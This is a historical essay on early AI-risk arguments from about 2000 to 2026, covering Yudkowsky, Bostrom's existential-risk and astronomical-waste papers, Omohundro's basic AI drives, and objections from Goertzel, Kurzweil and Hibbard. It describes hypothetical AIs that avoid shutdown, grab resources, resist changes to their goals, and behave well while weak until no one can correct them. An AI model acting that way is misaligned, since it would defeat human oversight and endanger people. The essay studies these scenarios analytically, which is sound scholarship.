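Yudkowsky gave readers reasons to be careful with his story. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he could not stand to read his old work, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year". He was also telling the story to make a point, and a single moment of insight suits that purpose better than a slow change of opinion. When the essays were later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the introduction presented them as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief".

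One commenter remembered most of this happening about a year earlier, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". This memory was also slightly off, since even the draft didn't come out until April 2001. The relief suggests that the commenter was thinking of when Yudkowsky started working on safety. That was well before 2002, but the essay is about when he became convinced that his old design was fatal.

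His messages from the period are better evidence, and they mostly support his date. In those from the spring of 2002, he contrasts evolution with intelligence and treats an AI as a being that makes choices. *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002), which he sent to SL4 on 18 September, already describes evolution and intelligence in the same terms. It defines "nonaccidental achievement" as a physical process reaching a goal state with some regularity across different kinds of system. Evolution qualifies, unlike the behaviour of stars, because the "goal" of reproduction explains much of the structure of very different organisms. He thought evolution and human reasoning both work by approximating Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

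Yudkowsky recalled that he could not generalise until the device in his story gave him a third example, but this message shows that by September he had made a good start with two. He did not mention any danger in it. In May 2003, in his first reply to Hibbard, he called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI receives and computations it can carry out. He also warned that people who did not understand AI might destroy the world with it by accident. He therefore held the new view by the spring of 2003, and "late 2002" is a reasonable date for it.

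Yudkowsky had considered the danger years earlier. In 1998 he considered whether superintelligences would want people's atoms, and in 2001 he described an AI that uses up the Solar System to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, a reference entry on that scenario, the idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The summary at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* already includes the question of whether an AI's actions will be "safe or uncaring". In 2008 he said that when he was younger he had been unsure whether a superintelligence could really behave like that. This fits the documents from 2001, where the disaster is one of several things that might go wrong. By 2003 he considered such a disaster the normal result of building an AI without understanding it.

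He had given an earlier account of his mistake in the 2004 essay. He wrote that he made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at 16 and didn't admit there was a problem until he was 20. He turned 21 in September 2000, so this agrees with the other evidence that he began work on safety that summer. The 2004 account is more flattering than the later memoir, because in it he goes straight from admitting the problem to asking the right questions about how to keep an AI's goals correctable. He did ask those questions in 2001, but the memoir is more accurate because the essay omits that for two years he also kept trying to raise money to start coding.

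## 2002–2008: the published argument that safety outweighs speed

Yudkowsky worked out his new view mostly on mailing lists. Academic readers were more likely to find the case for putting safety ahead of speed in the work of Nick Bostrom, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom began this work before Yudkowsky changed his mind. In April 2001, the month the Singularity Institute circulated its draft on Friendly AI, he gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. In a notice on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered a longer version and said he did not mean to "welter in gloom and doom".

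### Bostrom's catalogue of disasters

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People cannot learn to handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the first error. He sorted the disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humans survive but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", some kind of posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly loses everything people value.

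Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had considered the Singularity a success as long as a sufficiently powerful mind existed at the end, whatever had happened to humanity. By Bostrom's definitions, however, a superintelligence that pursues a worthless goal is a disaster even if it thrives.

He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of engineered viruses, grey goo and asteroids. His example of it was much the same as Yudkowsky's machine for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft for the analysis and thanked Brian Atkins, the institute's co-founder,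 for comments. An academic journal had therefore published a warning drawn from the institute's own writing while Yudkowsky was still trying to raise money to start coding.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he acknowledged that this figure was a judgement. He argued that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention, and complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any that avoids existential disaster.

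The same paper recommends getting superintelligence early. Bostrom doubted that anyone could ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and an adequate defence. Superintelligence had dangers of its own, but he wrote that people would have to face those "at some point no matter what".

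### Paperclips, and whether to hurry

A year later, Bostrom (2003) devoted a paper to superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It described a machine whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team could build such a machine by making a big enough mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example became the standard one because it is obvious that the goal is unwise and that the machine doesn't hate people.

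Bostrom used the argument Yudkowsky had made in 2001 to explain why the machine would keep its goal. He compared the machine to a friend, because someone who wants to become a person who will hurt you is not your friend. But he limited the argument more carefully than Yudkowsky had, to minds with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument need not apply to them. Bostrom thought this was a good reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal, though doing so makes sense only if the builders can get the goal right.

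He wanted that goal to be philanthropic, and worried that the builders might make the machine serve only themselves. He also suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. Yudkowsky proposed a much more elaborate version of this idea the following year in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

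Bostrom ended by considering how soon superintelligence should be built. He argued that people would probably have to face its risks eventually. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology and went well, it could protect them from nanotechnology's dangers, but if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

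The two halves of that phrase can conflict. The comparison works only if *s* is the same in both cases. But a hurried project has less time to be careful, and whatever it learns about safety while nanotechnology matures would raise *s*. Bostrom did not say how much delay was worth accepting for how much care, though he came closer to an answer in another paper published the same year.

### Why one percentage point is worth ten million years

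Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by making the case for speed far stronger than Yudkowsky ever had. Yudkowsky counted the people who die each day. Bostrom counted the people who could be living around other stars and are not. His estimate goes like this:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might get 10⁴² computing operations a second from the resources of each star, or 10⁵⁵ in all.
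3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so those computers could run some 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

For readers who doubted that a computer could simulate a person, he assumed that 10 billion biological humans could live around each star. On that assumption, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

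Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than hurrying. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because failing to colonise at all would lose far more than colonising late. Suppose that the stars remain usable for *T* years, that colonisation starts after a delay of *D* years, and that *p* is the chance that it ever happens. With *L* lives a year, the expected number of lives is

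*p* × *L* × (*T* − *D*).

Now compare starting at once, with a chance *p*, to starting after *D* years with a chance one percentage point higher. Waiting is better if

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*) > *p* × *T*, which means *D* < 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and the extra percentage point raises *p* from 99% to 100%, waiting is better for any delay up to 10 million years. If it raises *p* from 50% to 51%, the limit is nearly 20 million years. *L* appears on both sides and cancels, so the estimates of computing power don't affect the answer. Bostrom therefore reduced the utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

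The result depends on valuing a life in the distant future as much as one now. Bostrom thought the waste would still be enormous with some discounting of the future, but the ten-million-year figure holds only if the discount rate is very low. If the value of a life falls by 1% for each year it lies in the future, raising the chance from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of only about two years. Many philosophers regard such discounting as unjustified for human lives, and Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually do.

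Delaying superintelligence to make it safer helps only if the wait adds less risk than it removes. If each year without superintelligence carries a 0.1% chance of a war that permanently ends civilisation, waiting 10 to 20 years is enough to cancel a one-point reduction in risk. "Astronomical Waste" therefore does not contradict Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He thought that delay was an enormous loss, but that even a slight increase in the risk of never colonising space would be a greater one. He also expected nanotechnology to bring a dangerous period, and he wanted superintelligence early because he thought it would reduce the total risk.

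Bostrom therefore did not change his mind as Yudkowsky did. In each of these years he held that superintelligence might kill everyone and that people should want it early, and he judged both the danger and the case for speed by their effect on the chance of survival. He also did not share the belief that Yudkowsky had to give up, that posthumans would find their own goals whatever they started with. He was incredulous when Yudkowsky told him this in 1999, and in 2003 he wrote that the designers would have to choose the machine's original motives. These papers reveal little about his views before 2001, but they do not read like the work of someone correcting an earlier mistake.

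### The people who would die waiting

Nobody alive in 2003 would have benefited from a future that began ten million years later. Bostrom had raised this difficulty in his 2002 paper, writing that if a good future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster. In a note he cited the same figure of 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky had used to argue for speed, and left the problem open.

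In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who has duties to people who exist or will exist anyway but sees no loss in failing to create new ones. He first assumed that nobody now alive would live long enough to benefit from space colonization. Extinction would then deprive six billion people of an average of about 40 years of life each. He considered this a very large disaster, but roughly comparable in scale to poverty or disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else.

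He then argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a Singularity or a cure for ageing within a lifetime below 1%, because forecasters of technology have such a poor record. If either happened, people now alive might live for billions of subjective years. Even a small chance of that could be worth more to them than the rest of their ordinary lives. They would therefore have a very strong reason to prevent extinction, and an equally strong reason to speed up the technology, since they have to be alive when it arrives.

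Bostrom held that someone who cares about the total number of happy lives should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying with everyone else. He did not say which view was right, or which risk should weigh more for a person-affecting utilitarian.

### The faster and the slower path

An example with invented figures shows how the two views differ. Suppose the chance that war or another disaster ends civilisation before anyone builds a superintelligence is 10% on a faster path and 20% on a slower one. Someone who treats every superintelligence as a success, as Yudkowsky did when he compared two actions in his plan of 2000, prefers the faster path because its chance of success is 90% rather than 80%. Now suppose that a superintelligence has a 30% chance of destroying us if it is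 built in a hurry and a 10% chance if it is built slowly. The chance that we survive both dangers is then 63% on the faster path and 72% on the slower one, so the slower path is better.

| Outcome | Faster path | Slower path |
|---|---|---|
| Another disaster comes first | 10% | 20% |
| Superintelligence arrives and goes well | 63% | 72% |
| Superintelligence arrives and destroys us | 27% | 8% |

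The slower path is now better by nine percentage points, although it is twice as likely to end in some other disaster. The choice depends on how much the extra time reduces the chance of a fatal mistake. If that chance is 10% for the slower project, the faster one is better only if its own chance is below 20%, because at 20% the two are equally likely to succeed (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.9).

Whether the slower path is better also depends on the length of the delay. Someone who wants the most lives overall would multiply each path's chance of a good outcome by the usable time left. With a billion usable years, the slower path is better for any delay under 125 million years (0.72 × 875 million = 0.63 × 1 billion). People alive at the start benefit only if things go well *and* they live to see it, so the slower path is better for them on average only if more than 87.5% of them survive the wait (0.875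 × 0.72 = 0.63). At 55 million deaths a year in a population of six billion, that allows a delay of about 14 years.

So a person who cares only about people now living should still accept a delay for the sake of safety, but only about a decade. The 1990s campaigners for speed and the later advocates of caution could have agreed on every probability in the table and still chosen differently.

Readers soon took the paper as an argument about extinction. Peter (2007), in a post titled *Astronomical Waste* on an investor's blog, summarised it as showing that philanthropy should go primarily towards preventing disasters that would wipe out intelligent life. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use the phrase for the value lost through extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the value lost through delay.

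### Yudkowsky's chapter

Bostrom also gave Yudkowsky his first large academic audience. He and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which included Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". When Yudkowsky asked his mailing list for comments on a draft, he called the chapter the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

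Yudkowsky (2006) opened the August draft of the chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but people might press it if they believed it did something else. He then tried to explain why they would believe that.

His explanation starts with genetics. Suppose a complicated organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Then only one individual in 1,024 (2¹⁰) has the whole set, and natural selection can hardly favour a gene that is useless without the other nine. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in a species already has the parts it depends on. As a result, all humans share the same basic emotions and can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. This method fails for anything that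 did not evolve as a human, but people use it anyway without noticing. In an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, subjects heard stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth, and still tended to think of it in human terms when they answered questions.

Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky imagined asking the illustrator why a giant insect would want her. The imagined illustrator replied that the insect, once it had met human women, would realise that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and re-engineer its own tastes. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to make that change. Yudkowsky had once argued much as the illustrator did, though he did not mention this in the chapter. He had expected superintelligences to examine their goals and reason their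 way to the correct morality.

He then asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy one tiny circle, all biological life occupies a slightly larger one, and the rest contains nothing familiar. Two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, so he concluded that nobody can say what AIs in general will want. He also described a common error, which is to infer what an AI would do from what it could do. He called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. He found the same error in the argument that people should build a powerful AI because it could cure diseases, and in the argument that they should not because it could wipe out humanity.

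By that standard, the map does not show that AI is dangerous either. Engineers do not pick a design from it at random, so the share of possible minds that would be hostile is not the chance that they will build one. A commenter on the forum page *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* looked in the chapter for an explicit argument that catastrophe is likely, and reported finding nothing much like one in 44 pages. Yudkowsky made the more limited claim that if AI researchers built a powerful mind by accumulating techniques that happened to work, they would have no grounds for expecting it to be friendly. Civil engineers can say that a bridge will hold 30 tons because they picked a design they understood. He thought AI researchers were more like alchemists, who expected gold without knowing why their recipe should produce it.

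### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure. *Technical failure* is building an AI that doesn't work the way its builders think it does. *Philosophical failure* is trying to build the wrong thing, so that nobody benefits even if the builders succeed.

His example of philosophical failure was programmers who build an AI to put communism into practice. The first communists were idealists who expected their system to make people happier, a prediction that could be wrong. An AI that can learn would correct a false factual belief, such as one about astronomy. But if the programmers make communism the AI's goal, instead of the happiness they expect it to bring, the AI has no reason to abandon communism when people turn out to be miserable. He said the same would be true of libertarianism, which he had once promoted in his email signature.

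To illustrate technical failure, he retold a story that he admitted might be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without. They trained the network on 100, and it classified the other 100 perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

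The researchers in the story tested their work properly, but the test misled them because it had the same flaw as the training. Yudkowsky thought the same could happen with an AI's goals. His example was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to build what they had learned into them as their basic emotion. While such an AI is weak, the easiest way for it to see smiling people is to be useful to them. Once it has nanotechnology, it might get the same signal more easily from the tiny smiley faces that Yudkowsky had warned about in 2004. It would behave well throughout its development and fail only when nobody could correct it.

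Hibbard, one of the people Yudkowsky had asked for comments, accused him in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) of caring more for drama than for truth. He argued that face-recognition programs could already pick out individual people in surveillance video, so a network could certainly learn to tell a face from a cartoon. He also saw a contradiction in an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to know what a human being looks like. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, returned to the dispute and called the imagined machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker".

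Hibbard was right that more training examples would remove this particular confusion, and he had already replaced the 2001 proposal with one in which people's agreement corrects the machine's idea of happiness. But there is no contradiction if one part of the AI models the world and a separate part rates outcomes, because the model can become superb while the rating stays as training left it. When people said that the AI would surely know what its makers meant, Yudkowsky answered that nobody hands the code to the AI to look over, because the code *is* the AI. An AI will correct its rating only if its builders have found a way to make it do so, as Hibbard attempted in his later proposal.

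### One power, for good or ill

The chapter's title mentions both a positive and a negative factor because Yudkowsky thought both came from intelligence. When people hear that word they think of a professor, he wrote, when they should think of what separates humans from mice. Nothing about the soft bodies of early humans suggested that they would one day drive tanks. The village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point on a scale that starts with an amoeba, and he saw no reason for an AI to stop there.

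An AI that could rearrange matter as it liked could eliminate disease. It could also take people apart without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Anyone who underestimates this power therefore underestimates both the danger and the benefit, and may neglect what Yudkowsky still considered humanity's best hope against other existential risks.

Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom that it would be better for AI to come before nanotechnology. He had wanted the same order in 2000, but whereas he had then wanted AI sooner by almost any route, he now distinguished between kinds of progress. He counted faster computers as a net harm because they let people build an AI with less understanding and do nothing to make it Friendly. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.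 He thought it was acceptable to fail at building AI, but not to build one that wasn't Friendly.

His attitude to regulation had softened as well. In 2000 he had wanted supporters to fight any restriction on AI research and evade any that passed. In the chapter he still thought that limits on supercomputers would do little good, because computers were everywhere, but he wrote that he would make no significant effort to oppose them. He did not call for a halt, because he thought it would need everyone's agreement, which was impossible to get. He also thought that a sudden jump in intelligence would probably give the first superintelligence control of the future. He therefore wanted somebody to build a Friendly one first, and to get it right on the first attempt.

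### Omohundro's drives

Yudkowsky had warned against jumping from what an AI could do to what it would do. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to work out what it would do. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, named four drives that he expected in any AI that improves itself: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, and creativity. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the case more fully and argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm.

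By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He reasoned in roughly these steps:

1. An AI that seeks a goal will do better if it understands how it works and can improve itself, so it has reason to do both.
2. An AI that changes itself needs to know what the changes are for. It will therefore make its goals clear and express them as a utility function of the kind economists use. An AI that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could waste its resources going round in circles.
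3. Whatever the utility function favours, the AI can usually get more of it by continuing to run and by having more resources.

Even a goal as harmless as winning at chess could give a machine that understood its situation reasons to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off. More computers would let it search more positions, and it could not win games once it was off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post from Utrecht University, describes the supposed danger as a system whose goals always justify the means.

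In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would not be selfish, because selfishness is a product of evolution. Omohundro explained how an AI with neither evolved instincts nor concern for itself as such could act as if it had them. In the same year as Omohundro's argument, Roko complained that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds tend to become optimizers. Omohundro's second step gave a reason to expect this, though he had no example of it happening.

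The argument begins to apply only when an AI is "sufficiently advanced" to model the wider world, including itself, and act on what it learns. An ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves and has no representation of its own off switch, so it has no drive to protect itself however well it plays. Even for a more advanced system, the argument shows only that the AI has a reason to take resources, which other reasons could outweigh. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two of the institute's researchers, later tried to put the claim into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they called the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

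Omohundro presented his paper in 2008 at a workshop after the first conference on artificial general intelligence, to many of the people trying to build it. In his ten-minute slot, he told them that almost all sufficiently powerful AIs, including "all the systems we have discussed at this conference", would converge on the same architecture. Ben Goertzel, who had been working on such a system for years, co-edited the proceedings in which the paper appeared.

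## 2001–2010: those in the same circles who did not change their minds

Goertzel had argued with Yudkowsky about AI safety for years and, by his own account, had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky wrote on the subject, but he kept trying to build AGI. Several other people in the same small circle heard the case for caution and rejected at least part of it. None of them doubted that AI could become far more powerful than people, so their reasons help identify which of Yudkowsky's other premises had made him stop.

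### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky visited his New York company, Webmind, in 2000 and tried to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about making it safe. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, the programming language he wanted to use to build an AGI himself. Yudkowsky began working on safety only in about August 2000, so if the visit took place that year, it was probably late in the year.

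The two men stayed on good terms. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's next company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI that started from Novamente's code. Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research in title, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The connection weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Once the institute decided OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. So the institute had helped start an AGI project without any proof that the result would be safe, several years after Yudkowsky concluded that such a project would probably kill everyone if it succeeded.

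In 2010 Goertzel posted about his current AGI work, and readers influenced by the institute replied that they hoped it would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. He answered with an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, also published. The Scary Idea was that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe people out, but he objected to the step from "might" to "highly likely". He could find no clear argument for that step, so he put one together himself.

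| Step in the argument | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose its respect for them | Human values are fairly robust, since they already take many forms and have changed throughout history |
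| At some level of ability, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it (a "hard takeoff") | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and the path to that point will be fairly gradual |
| Unless the AGI was provably Friendly to begin with, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce one that does not respect people's right to exist | Nobody can estimate this yet, because it depends on features that people will discover by experimenting |

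His answer on the second step is the weakest. Human values have survived great change, but the people who held them always had much the same evolved brains, and an AGI would not have such a brain. He later gave a better reply on the first step, arguing that nobody will pick a mind at random. People will build what he called "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This answers the argument from the map of all possible minds, but not Omohundro's argument that an AI would seek resources because they are useful for almost any goal, including one that its makers chose with care.

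Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. And he suspected that any mind running on a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to provable safety than anything the institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

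There is an answer to this that does not require certainty about physics. An AI that rewrites itself many times gives its goals many chances to go wrong. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them, they survive a million rewrites with a probability of

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%,

and ten million rewrites with a probability of about 0.005%. A small chance of error at every step is therefore fatal in the long run, and a proof that each new version keeps the old goals is one way to remove it. The sum assumes that nothing ever detects and repairs a mistake. Goertzel expected people to be watching and learning the whole time.

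Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and helpers for scientists, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would develop theory from these experiments. People could then decide whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies. But an AI may behave well only while it is weak, as in Yudkowsky's example of a machine that pleases people until it has the power to do without them. Goertzel's plan works if there is a long period in which AGIs are clever enough to be informative but still too weak to do much damage.

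Goertzel thought waiting was dangerous too. Many people die each day, other destructive technologies were coming, and he suspected humans could not manage them without help from AGI. One commenter had compared going ahead without certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied that anyone who held back beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma". In 2000, Yudkowsky had also given the daily deaths and the other technologies as reasons to hurry, and he never refuted either reason. He had come to believe that they mattered little compared with the chance of a fatal mistake, which Goertzel thought was much smaller than Yudkowsky did.

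### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

Fifteen years later, in his reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel wrote that his main objection had not changed. He accepted that a mind of any intelligence could in theory have any values, but thought that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also show more warmth, and humans extend their compassion more widely than other mammals do. But mammals evolved to care for their young, so the pattern may be due more to their ancestry than to intelligence. He also pointed out that training visibly changes how today's language models behave, and took this as a hint that AIs can learn values.

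He now puts more weight on who builds AGI. He runs projects meant to spread its development and control among thousands or millions of people, because he thinks a system with so many contributors is less likely to end up with a narrow and destructive goal. He worries that talk of doom will drive the work underground or leave it to a small elite. He also fears that machines will take people's jobs faster than new ones appear, and that the resulting unrest will be a bad setting for the first AGIs to develop in.

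In a 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira got Goertzel to separate what AI could do from what it would do. Goertzel agreed at once that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that buggy software connected to the American military's weapons might do so with much less intelligence. He expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in ability within another six to twelve months, possibly sooner if the AGI were not cautious about altering its own mind. He would not estimate the chance of doom, and when pressed he offered "π percent". Asked whether he would double the speed of everybody's AI research, he said yes, because he thought his own group would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government.

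This forecast leaves Goertzel's 2010 plan with much less time. If the dangerous stage begins within a year of human-level AGI, people will have to learn most of what they need to know from systems below that level. He still calls the orthogonality thesis dishonest and misleading. Yet he said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate whatever its starting point, and hadn't "quite managed to yet". Yudkowsky believed more or less that in 1997. Goertzel relies instead on giving the AGI a good start and a good upbringing.

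### Kurzweil's merger

In 2010 Goertzel named Kurzweil, Hanson and Bostrom as people who knew the institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom came closest to accepting it, since he had published his own warnings about badly programmed superintelligence. Kurzweil was the furthest from accepting it. He expected machines as capable as humans by 2029, but he also expected people to merge with them.

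Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, described a proposal that Kurzweil gave in a popular talk at a computer graphics conference in 2000. Swarms of tiny robots would travel through the capillaries to each of the brain's 100 billion neurons and link them by radio to machines outside. A machine could then give the brain artificial neurons to grow into, and a human mind could gradually expand or move into the machine. If the superintelligences were enhanced people, nobody would need to work out what goals an alien superintelligence would have by default.

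Hibbard thought this would be dangerous for a different reason. Humans are selfish, he wrote, and they live together tolerably well partly because they are nearly equal. The highest IQ on record is only about twice the average, whereas the largest computer at the time might be 10,000 or 100,000 times as powerful as an ordinary one. People who kept their own brains would be at the mercy of those who moved into machines. Vinge had raised the same doubt in 1993 about enhancing creatures that evolved to compete.

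The merger also has to happen in time. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, which gives people enough time to upgrade themselves along with their machines. Goertzel remembers telling him that he was right about 2029 but had underestimated how fast progress would be after that, because a human-level AGI could rewrite its own code and design its own hardware. If an AGI got far ahead of people within a year, few of them would have merged with it, and its own goals would matter again. Kurzweil's optimism depends on gradual progress at least as much as on the technology for merging.

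### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Hibbard already thought AI was dangerous. He wanted the law to require intelligent machines to love all humans, and in the 2001 article he suggested how to build one that did. He rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous and he did not want a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes in them. In his alternative, which Yudkowsky later attacked, a simple machine would learn to recognise human happiness, and a more intelligent machine would use the result as its basic emotions. Human happiness would reward the more intelligent machine and unhappiness would punish it. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and those predictions would act as rewards too.

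He recognised some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother does her children. He also thought it must have no interests of its own.

Yudkowsky objected that tiny artificial faces might satisfy such a machine as well as happy people would. He made the same point in May 2003 with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", three years before he used smiley faces in his chapter for Bostrom's book. Hibbard answered that a mind that reacts directly to a signal isn't intelligent, because an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. A baby at first loves its mother for warmth, milk and the sound of her voice, but as it learns, it attaches those simple values to everything it knows about her. Hibbard argued that an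 AI would likewise come to associate human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and good health. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but it had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The example is a good one, but it works because Hibbard cares about his wife. A man who valued only the sound would have found it easier to use the tape recorder. Hibbard can use his model of the world to predict what will produce the sound, but something else in him rules out the recording. The proposal doesn't explain how the machine would acquire whatever makes him reject it.

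When Hibbard complained in 2006 that no competent designer would build a machine that confused a smiley with a face, Yudkowsky replied that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples. Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had demonstrated only particular systems that failed trivially, not a general problem. Yudkowsky tried to supply the general argument in *Magical Categories*, which he posted in 2008. That argument depends on the difference between telling two things apart and putting them in the right category.

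A computer can tell that two images differ by comparing them dot by dot, but it needs a rule to categorise them. A black-and-white image 256 dots wide and 256 high has 65,536 dots, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, which makes 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) possible rules. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining rules, so no realistic number of examples can narrow them down to one. The learner has to prefer some rules to others from the start. Suppose programmers show an AI three human smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats and boats labelled "no". The rule "human smiles" fits all the examples, and so does the rule "human smiles and molecular smiley faces". Hibbard finds the second rule absurd because he knows what he wants the AI to do, but the AI can't learn that from the pictures alone.

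The counting argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to programs that learn to recognise cats. Those programs work well because the rules they tend to learn are often close to the ones people have in mind. But Yudkowsky had a second argument, which applies even if recognition is perfect. A machine whose goal is to see real human smiles, and which has enough power, can fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard had changed the proposal in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep correcting what the machine counted as happiness. Yudkowsky thought a machine built this way would mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

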